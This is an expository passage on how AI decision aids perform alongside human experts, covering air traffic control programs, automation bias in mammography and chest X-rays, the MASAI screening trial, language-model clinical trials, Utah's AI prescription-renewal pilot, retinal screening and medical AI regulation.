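The written reports helped Hawk's developers improve it. In January the assessor noted that aircraft had missed the height agreed with the next sector in three cases, and that Hawk planned only a short way ahead. The developers changed Hawk to prioritise exit heights and detect conflicts earlier, and in August every aircraft left the sector at the right height. Both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises, so the August grades may overstate how well Hawk would do on new ones.

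Hawk failed on safety although it never let two aircraft come too close. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to "ensure" separation. Controllers ensure separation by giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 30,000 feet and another has to climb from 25,000 to 35,000 feet across its path. A controller could clear the second aircraft to climb all the way, expecting it to be well above the first before their paths cross. But if it climbs slowly or the pilot responds late, the two may come too close. The controller ensures separation by clearing it only to 29,000 feet until the aircraft have passed each other, so that they stay apart even if the radio fails.

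If the climb goes as expected, both instructions result in zero conflicts. Suppose an instruction that fails to ensure separation brings aircraft dangerously close once in a thousand times. A program that gave six such instructions during its exam would still have a 99.4% chance of finishing without an incident. Instructors can identify the fault from a single run because they judge what could have happened as well as what did.

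Software can check part of this standard too. Kent and colleagues describe Mallard, another rule-based program, which simulates each plan before using it, including a case in which aircraft receive no further instructions for 15 minutes. It rejects any plan that would let aircraft come too close to each other. A learned model's instructions could go through the same check, whether or not a controller would have chosen them.

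Falcon scored lower than Hawk on controlling partly because it tends to use highly optimised paths instead of the orderly, repeatable techniques that instructors teach. Those techniques help a colleague who takes over a sector understand what is happening in it. But Falcon may have lost some marks because its methods were unfamiliar to instructors, not because it controlled traffic less well. To find out, researchers would need to know whether instructors' grades predict later incidents, which Carvell and colleagues did not test.

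## Experiments with doctors and drivers who use the predictions

Most approved medical AI tools assist a doctor instead of deciding alone, and carmakers require drivers to watch the road when they use most automated steering. Both arrangements depend on the person noticing when the machine is wrong. There is some reason to doubt that people will, because the air traffic controllers accepted more of the advice presented as a machine's when they were busy. Researchers can test whether people notice errors by controlling what advice they see and checking their answers.

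### Radiologists who receive wrong suggestions

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice when their own evidence should lead them to reject it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the results with the group sizes in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

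| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The experiment compared right advice with wrong advice but did not test the radiologists without advice, so it does not show how often they would have erred alone.

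Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, included that comparison and used a commercial product. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases unaided and then judged them again six weeks later with the software's marks on the images. Biopsies or three years of follow-up had established which women had cancer. In the 14 cases where the software had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. In another 14 cases, the software had marked healthy tissue as suspicious. The readers correctly cleared 39% of these women with the software, up from 21% unaided.

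Both changes would also appear if the readers had recalled fewer women the second time. The design cannot rule this out because everyone read unaided first. Eye tracking gives some evidence of automation bias, because the readers' gaze changed only when the software was wrong. They looked at slightly fewer points per second when it had missed a cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise developers to prioritise reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks.

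These experiments include far more machine errors than a clinic would see, so they measure what happens when the software fails rather than its average effect. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a test with a more ordinary share of errors, in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, the radiologists were better at distinguishing the women with cancer from those without it, and they spent more time looking at the actual lesions.

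### Combining a prediction with one's own knowledge

Doctors can combine a machine's prediction with their own judgement badly even when they neither defer to it nor ignore it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. The researchers randomised whether the radiologists also saw an AI prediction, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The radiologists then gave the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would treat or follow it up.

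The AI, called CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 X-rays labelled from radiologists' reports, so it largely copied experts. Researchers also measured accuracy against expert opinion, using the average judgement of five chest specialists at another hospital. By that standard, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Some of that lead may come from consistency alone, which helps any model scored against a panel.

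Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction moved about 18% closer to it, but on average they were no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. An ideal combination of the radiologist's judgement and the AI's prediction would have reached an AUC of 0.88, so the predictions could have made the radiologists more accurate. AI assistance improved accuracy when the AI gave a high probability that an abnormality was absent, and reduced it when the prediction was uncertain.

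To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists updated their beliefs:

log(final odds) = b · log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d · log(own odds)

Odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how much more likely its prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. An ideal reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count the AI's evidence only as far as it adds to what they already know. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

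The second mistake is the harmful one. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients, a radiologist puts the probability at 50% because of a faint shadow, and the AI predicts 40% because of the same shadow. The AI's prediction adds almost no information, so the radiologist should stay near 50%. But 40% is far above the usual 10%. A radiologist who treated it as independent evidence and gave it full weight would multiply the odds of an abnormality by six. Even with the low weight of 0.26, the radiologist's estimate would rise to 61%. If radiologists' only mistake had been to give the AI too little weight, its predictions would still have improved their decisions, though by less than they could have.

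### The MASAI screening trial

The largest randomised trial of a person working with a predictor took place in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, called MASAI, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

The software's training differed from CheXpert's. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) report in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* that its developers used more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 with biopsy-confirmed cancers and some with cancers that radiologists had earlier missed. The software could therefore learn to detect cancers that radiologists would have labelled as healthy tissue.

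*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 randomised women. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next round. This is a good test because it does not depend on the screening radiologists' judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinicians, gives the detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same women.

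| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% less reading. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Lund University still headlined its announcement *AI support in breast cancer screening: Fewer missed cancer cases*. The trial set out to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, with a limit of 20% more interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, which is within that limit.

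The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening instead of 5.0 would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the additional cancers found at screening, some of which might never have harmed the patient. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

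MASAI tested a whole screening process and had no group in which the software decided alone, so it cannot show what the radiologists contributed. Lehnen and colleagues' study of 15,356 women at six German sites gives some indication of their contribution. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and any case that either radiologist or the software flagged went to a meeting of experts.

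| Who flags cases | Cancers found | Cases sent to the meeting | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 102 | 1,223 | 424 |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| Two radiologists and the software | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |

The software found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed, and the radiologists found 13 that it had missed. This was not a randomised trial, and the total of 115 cancers excludes any that all three missed. But the software and the radiologists clearly made different errors, and using both caught more cancers, though it also led to more meetings and recalls.

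### Trials of language models

Language models can advise on almost any clinical question, and randomised trials of their advice have had mixed results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave physicians written cases to diagnose and randomised whether they could use a language model as well as their usual resources. The 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians without it. Like the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study, the physicians had access to better answers but mostly failed to benefit from them.

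Medical students gained much more in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 participants. Students with a language model listed the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. No unaided student got the right answer for one rare disease. People who know little have the most to gain from good advice, but Dratsch and colleagues' least experienced radiologists were also the worst at resisting bad advice. Training may not solve this. Sánchez reports a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled even doctors who had taken a course in using AI. The trial's registration, Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, lists 44 participants.

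*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in Kenya that used real patients, who could recover or get worse, instead of written cases. It covered 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, where clinical officers, who are not doctors, provide much of the care. The researchers randomised 103 officers to use the clinics' record system with or without a tool built on GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI. According to epocrates, the tool compared each note with national guidelines as the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red alert. The officer decided how to respond.

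Officers with the tool wrote more complete notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and chose sounder treatment plans, according to reviewers who did not know which officers had it. But their patients' short-term outcomes were not measurably better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, according to ReachMD.

The trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm from the tool. With about 4,800 patients in each group and a failure rate near 2%, the difference between groups is uncertain by at least 0.6 percentage points either way. Most people with a minor illness recover whatever the clinician does. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that an alert had led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Alerts may help in cases like this one, but too rarely to change the average.

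The result is a useful check on an earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), which estimated that it would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000 at this chain of clinics. Every clinician who had used the tool and answered the study's survey said it improved their care. Neither the estimates nor the survey measured whether patients recovered.

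### Deciding which cases to hand over

If doctors combine predictions with their own judgement poorly, a hospital could instead give each case to whichever of the two is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a model to make that choice. The model has an output for each possible diagnosis and one more that means "defer". Training raises the output for the correct diagnosis, and also raises "defer" whenever the expert's recorded answer was correct. With enough data, the model learns a simple rule:

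defer if the expert's chance of being right on this kind of case > the model's own chance

If a model assigns its diagnosis an 80% probability of being correct, the scan should go to an expert when experts are right on 85% of similar scans, and stay with the model when they are right on 75%. The choice depends on the expert's accuracy on similar scans, not their overall accuracy.

CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a similar rule to an existing model. It learns from past cases which ranges of the model's score mean a case is better left to a clinician. On past British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual double reading while missing no more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. These figures come from clinicians' recorded opinions, and no clinician used CoDoC while reading the mammograms.

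Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between the AI and the radiologists in their study. When they penalized missed disease very heavily, the best division involved radiologists in 51% of cases, mostly without showing them the AI's prediction, and left the rest to the AI. If the radiologists had been ideal reasoners, the best division would have paired them with the AI far more often.

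A hospital can also divide the work by doctor instead of by case. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, trained an algorithm on pregnancy outcomes, using records of Chinese couples who had free health checks before pregnancy. They then used it to replace the 46% of doctors whom it outperformed. On held-out records, the algorithm and the remaining doctors together identified 46.6% more of the abnormal births than the doctors had, with 10.1% fewer false alarms. A version that chose case by case did no better. The algorithm was mediocre, with an AUC just above 0.68, so much of the gain came from avoiding the weakest human decisions.

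All these rules assume that experts will behave as they did in the training data, which may not be true once a rule is in use. A radiologist who receives only the cases that were difficult for the model may tire sooner or change how readily they suspect disease. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could change what people expect of the cases they receive. In the example above, if the experts' accuracy on the deferred scans fell from 85% to 75%, giving them those scans would do harm, and the rule would keep doing so until someone retrained the model.

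### Loss of skill

One reason experts' accuracy might fall is that they get out of practice. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible adenomas on the screen. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they didn't.

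A 2025 study examined the same skill with the software off. Sánchez reports that doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational and nobody randomised the doctors or patients, so a change in who came for the procedure, or in how the clinics decided when to use the software, could explain some or all of the fall. The result is a reason for concern and for a controlled test, but it does not prove that AI erodes skill.

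If the loss is real, it would also make future models worse. Developers often train a new version on recordings that doctors have labelled, and a growth the doctor no longer notices goes into the data as healthy bowel. Laboratory tests of removed tissue cannot correct these labels, because doctors send the laboratory only what they have noticed. If the doctors work with the software on, their labels will also tend to repeat its answers. The next model could then agree with doctors more closely than the last one, while the model and the doctors miss the same growths. Developers can guard against this by having some doctors label cases without assistance and by following patients to find the cancers everyone missed.

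### Drivers who supervise automation

Supervising automated steering is harder than a radiologist's task because the driver has no time to get a second opinion. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes without trouble, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed even though they were looking at the object. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them, but neither measure prevented the crashes. This was apparently because the drivers expected the car to avoid the object. A camera that checks where a driver is looking would not detect this problem.

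Drivers who have stopped watching the road need time to take over. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a simulator study in which 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control after a non-urgent request. At 108 km/h, a car travels 60 metres in 2 seconds and 780 metres in 26. People respond faster in an emergency, but the range shows that an average takeover time is a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers need.

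Attention also declines over weeks of use. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) filmed volunteers who drove cars with automated features for a month. Drivers whose cars kept themselves in the lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. The group was small and the study had no randomised comparison, but the decline is unsurprising. Each uneventful trip gives drivers more reason to trust the car, and they get almost no practice in catching failures that happen once in many thousands of kilometres.

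### When the pair beats either alone

Suppose a model is right in a share p of cases. A person who sees its advice answers correctly with probability r when the advice is right and w when it is wrong. The pair's accuracy is then

p·r + (1 − p)·w

The pair beats the model only if (1 − p)·w is greater than p·(1 − r), that is, if the person corrects more errors than they introduce by overruling good advice. As the model improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more good advice to overrule. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the suggestions were right for 70% of the 40 later mammograms. The last column shows how quickly the balance shifts by calculating what the same r and w would give with a better model.

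| Radiologists | Pair's accuracy, suggestions 70% right | Pair's accuracy, suggestions 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 62% | 74% |
| Moderately experienced | 64% | 76% |
| Very experienced | 71% | 79% |

Only the very experienced group would beat the 70% model, and only narrowly. No group would come close to the 90% model. The calculation treats every wrong rating as equally bad, which is unfair to radiologists who were one step too cautious on the scale. The value of w might also fall further once people got used to a model that was rarely wrong.

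A person working with a model can also do better than the person alone without doing better than the model alone. That is enough to justify using the tool, but not the claim that the person keeps it safe. To do better than both, the person needs something that the model lacks, such as the clinical history in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, and has to use it before the model's answer influences their own. The German screening study met those conditions unusually well. The radiologists read first and saw the software's result later, disagreements were settled at a meeting, and biopsies showed whether suspicious cases were cancer. Four of the 13 cancers that the software would have missed without the radiologists were triple-negative, an aggressive type. A driver has no comparable chance to decide first and compare afterwards, because the car is already making its mistake by the time the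 driver can see it.

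## Medical systems in use: prescribing, screening and what regulators ask for

In the German screening study, radiologists formed their own view before they saw the software's output. In a prescribing programme in Utah, an AI system first questions the patient and proposes a decision, and a doctor then judges the proposal from the information the AI has gathered.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

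Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot, began renewing prescriptions for Utah residents in January 2026. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah can suspend its own rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

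The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances. A renewal proceeds as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the prescription label or pill bottle.
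2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds patients' medication histories.
3. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a physician.

Physicians check less as the pilot goes on.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
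|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

How often physicians agree with the AI is a benchmark in all three phases, but the regulatory agreement sets no minimum rate. Doctronic's application relied on similar evidence. In a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, whose authors included the company's founders, the system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%.

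### What the reviewers agreed with

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that gives roughly these numbers:

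| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more information or review |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalates | 87 | 193 |

Overall agreement is therefore about 85%, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.61, just above the level McHugh considers adequate for health research. Both figures are probably higher than they would be if the physicians had decided independently, because they were reviewing the system's recommendations and may have deferred to them (automation bias).

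The state also reported that in 97% of cases, at least one of two physicians considered the renewal appropriate. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that the second physician reviewed renewals that the first did not approve. The second physician therefore approved about six of every nine of those renewals.

Nobody gave the approved renewals a second look, so this procedure could only raise the score. Suppose the two physicians are interchangeable, so that the second would have questioned the first's approvals as often as the second approved what the first had questioned. For every 100 recommended renewals, the results would then be:

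- both approve 85
- only one approves 12
- both want more information on 3

The share of renewals counted as appropriate is 97% if either physician's approval is enough, but 85% if both must approve. A third physician who reviewed only the remaining three cases could raise the 97% further without any change in the AI.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's Medical Licensing Board, claims that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is plausible, because by the estimate above the two physicians would agree on 88 of the 100 renewals, close to the 91% for the AI. But they would agree mostly because both approve most renewals. When the first physician questioned a renewal, the second did so only about a third of the time. Agreement rates cannot show whether the first physician often worried needlessly or the second often missed a real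 problem.

Both physicians also judged the renewals from what the AI had gathered. If the patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, neither the AI nor the reviewers would know about it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a full health record may contain but a Surescripts record does not reliably include, such as kidney tests, blood-pressure trends, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. It acknowledges that these gaps matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

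The office still decided not to require access to the full record. It noted that Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and that busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little individual review. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a requirement could exclude people who have the most to gain. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and document the reason if they decline.

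The office argues less convincingly that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record would matter most. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, which the same memorandum gives as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant. The memorandum also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list and requiring laboratory results for several blood thinners. The state's presentation reports that one drug has since come off the list.

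### The dispute over safety

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote a letter on 20 April asking for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They had learned about the pilot only after it was running. They argued that a clinician needs to reassess the patient for each refill, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

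The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that a physician was reviewing every renewal, and that the second phase would begin only if the first showed consistent safety. This is a good answer for the first phase, when a physician can stop a bad renewal before the patient gets the drug, but it doesn't settle whether the results can justify removing that check. The officials invited the board to examine how often the AI and physicians agreed, but those agreement rates have the problems described above.

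The American College of Physicians (2026) made this objection in June, writing that reported concordance rates do not, "standing alone, establish that the tool is safe for independent clinical use". It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses important problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or serves some patient groups worse than others.

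In response to criticism, the state set up a working group with the board and began an independent evaluation, but the published five-month results came from Doctronic's own physicians. In October 2026 the state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test AI tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

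Another risk is that Doctronic will loosen its system in response to reviewers' complaints that it is too cautious. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If the system approved every renewal that physicians thought it had escalated needlessly, overall agreement would rise from 85% to about 94%. But no setting can pick out only those renewals, so a looser one would probably also let through some patients who needed a physician. The state's office said it was not rushing to make the system less cautious.

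### How much harm 250 patients can hide

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The page does not give the number of patients. Suppose it had reached 250, the planned size of the first phase. If each patient independently has a probability p of serious harm, the chance of seeing none is

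(1 − p)^250

If none of 250 patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, there is a 5% chance of seeing no harm among 250 patients. For n patients, the upper limit is approximately 3/n.

| Patients with no serious harm | Highest rate not ruled out | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 1 in 417 |
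| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

If the rate of serious harm were 1.2%, a service that renewed drugs for 100,000 people would seriously harm 1,200 of them. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but a pilot with 250 patients is too small to establish that. The pilot also has no comparison group, so it cannot show how the AI compares with ordinary renewals, which sometimes cause harm too.

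In the first phase, physicians could stop bad renewals, so an absence of harm is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. The calculation also assumes that someone notices every case of harm. If only half were noticed, the limit for 250 patients would double to 2.4%. Damage from a drug that no longer suits a patient can take months to appear, and the patient's usual doctor may not know about the renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, although the renewal does appear in the Surescripts record.

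Sampling in the third phase may also miss rare errors. If ten renewals in a month are dangerous, a random 5% sample has a 60% chance of including none of them, and a 10% sample has a 35% chance. Reviewing a larger share of renewals for risky drugs would make such misses less likely.

### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system chooses a patient's first treatment instead of renewing an existing one. Nolla Health's system can prescribe from a short list of acne treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

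The task is harder in one respect, because no clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug. But a wrong acne cream usually does less damage than a wrong blood thinner, so a shorter first stage may be reasonable. If none of the first 100 patients was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3%.

Nolla's contract also deals with a problem the state found in Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's output. It also provides for state-vetted outside auditors to validate the company's data.

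On 24 November the same office published draft legislation that would define "meaningful review" by a clinician. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the clinician would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient received it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or reviewing with too little time or information would not count. The later phases of both pilots would therefore not meet this definition and could continue only under a temporary agreement with the state.

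### Retinal screening in ordinary clinics

AI retinal screening has been in use longer than AI prescribing, and its first difficulties had little to do with the accuracy of the predictions. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses using Google's system in 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. The nurses had been sending photographs to specialists and sometimes waiting weeks for an answer. The system could grade a good photograph almost immediately.

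The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses put through it in the first six months because their quality was too poor. Most clinics had no room that staff could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the pictures came out dim. Under the study's rules, patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

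The tests on past photographs could not have revealed most of this. Refusing to grade a poor image is sensible and protects the system's accuracy on the rest. But patients whose images are rejected still need an answer, so a fair evaluation has to count those images too.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) tested a deep-learning system on 7,940 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images, and had about the same specificity. A panel of specialists set the reference standard, and the study did not measure whether fewer people lost their sight.

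A different system increased eye screening in an American trial of 164 young people with diabetes (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*). Everyone offered an AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor had an eye examination within six months. An AI that is slightly less accurate than a specialist could still find more disease if most patients never see the specialist.

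Good results from one product do not show that others work as well. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven retinal screening systems on photographs of 23,724 American veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, its accuracy can become misleading, even when researchers measure it against outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using examples such as a model that predicts how long cancer patients will live. Doctors might withhold radiotherapy from patients with a poor prognosis, although fast-growing tumours may respond best to it.

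Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours and 1,000 with fast-growing ones. With treatment, 70% of the first group and 40% of the second survive for six months. A model trained on these records predicts survival for slow tumours and death for fast ones. The hospital then stops treating patients predicted to die, and survival in that group falls to 20%.

| | Before doctors use the model | After |
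|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 700 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 400 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Correct predictions | 65% | 75% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Deaths | 900 | 1,100 |

The model looks more accurate because 200 more patients have died, as it predicted. A hospital that monitored only the model's accuracy would conclude that the model was working well. The same thing can happen after a cardiac arrest if a prediction of death leads doctors to withdraw life support.

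The same error can also make a helpful model look useless. If the hospital had instead given the patients with fast-growing tumours a better treatment that raised their survival to 70%, the model would have helped to save 300 lives, but its accuracy would have fallen to 50% and its AUC to 0.5.

Comparing predicted probabilities with observed rates gives some warning of harm. In the harmful case, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. If the hospital then retrained the model on the new data, it would predict 20% and the discrepancy would disappear. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in the simple setting they analyse, a model whose probabilities match outcomes both before and after its introduction has not changed those outcomes, so it has not improved them. To find out whether a model helps, a hospital has to compare patients whose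 doctors use it with similar patients whose doctors do not, ideally by randomising them, as the MASAI breast screening trial did.

### What regulators accept as proof

Neither American nor European law generally requires a trial of that kind for medical AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for reasonable assurance that a new type of device is safe and effective. For most AI devices, the developer takes an easier route and shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often by testing the software on past cases.

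Under a 2016 law, the FDA does not review certain software that advises health professionals, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly. But the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's prescription renewals, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

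American hospitals may also soon receive less information about the tools they buy. Nonalgorithmic reports that from 28 December 2026 a federal rule will no longer require certified health-record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs. Utah's draft legislation would have hospitals obtain that information before using a tool. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work.

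The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation. For software, official guidance divides the evidence into three parts: that the output is validly linked to the patient's condition, that the software computes this output reliably, and that using the software produces clinically relevant results in the intended patients. For a model trained on expert labels, the first part means the developer has to show that the labels themselves reflect the patient's condition.

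The EU's AI Act adds duties for medical AI that needs an outside assessment under the medical device rules. Developers must manage risks, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, state the system's accuracy and monitor the system after sale. They must also design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and does not specify whether the correct answers should come from experts or from outcomes. The duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028. The device rules therefore remain the main test for now.

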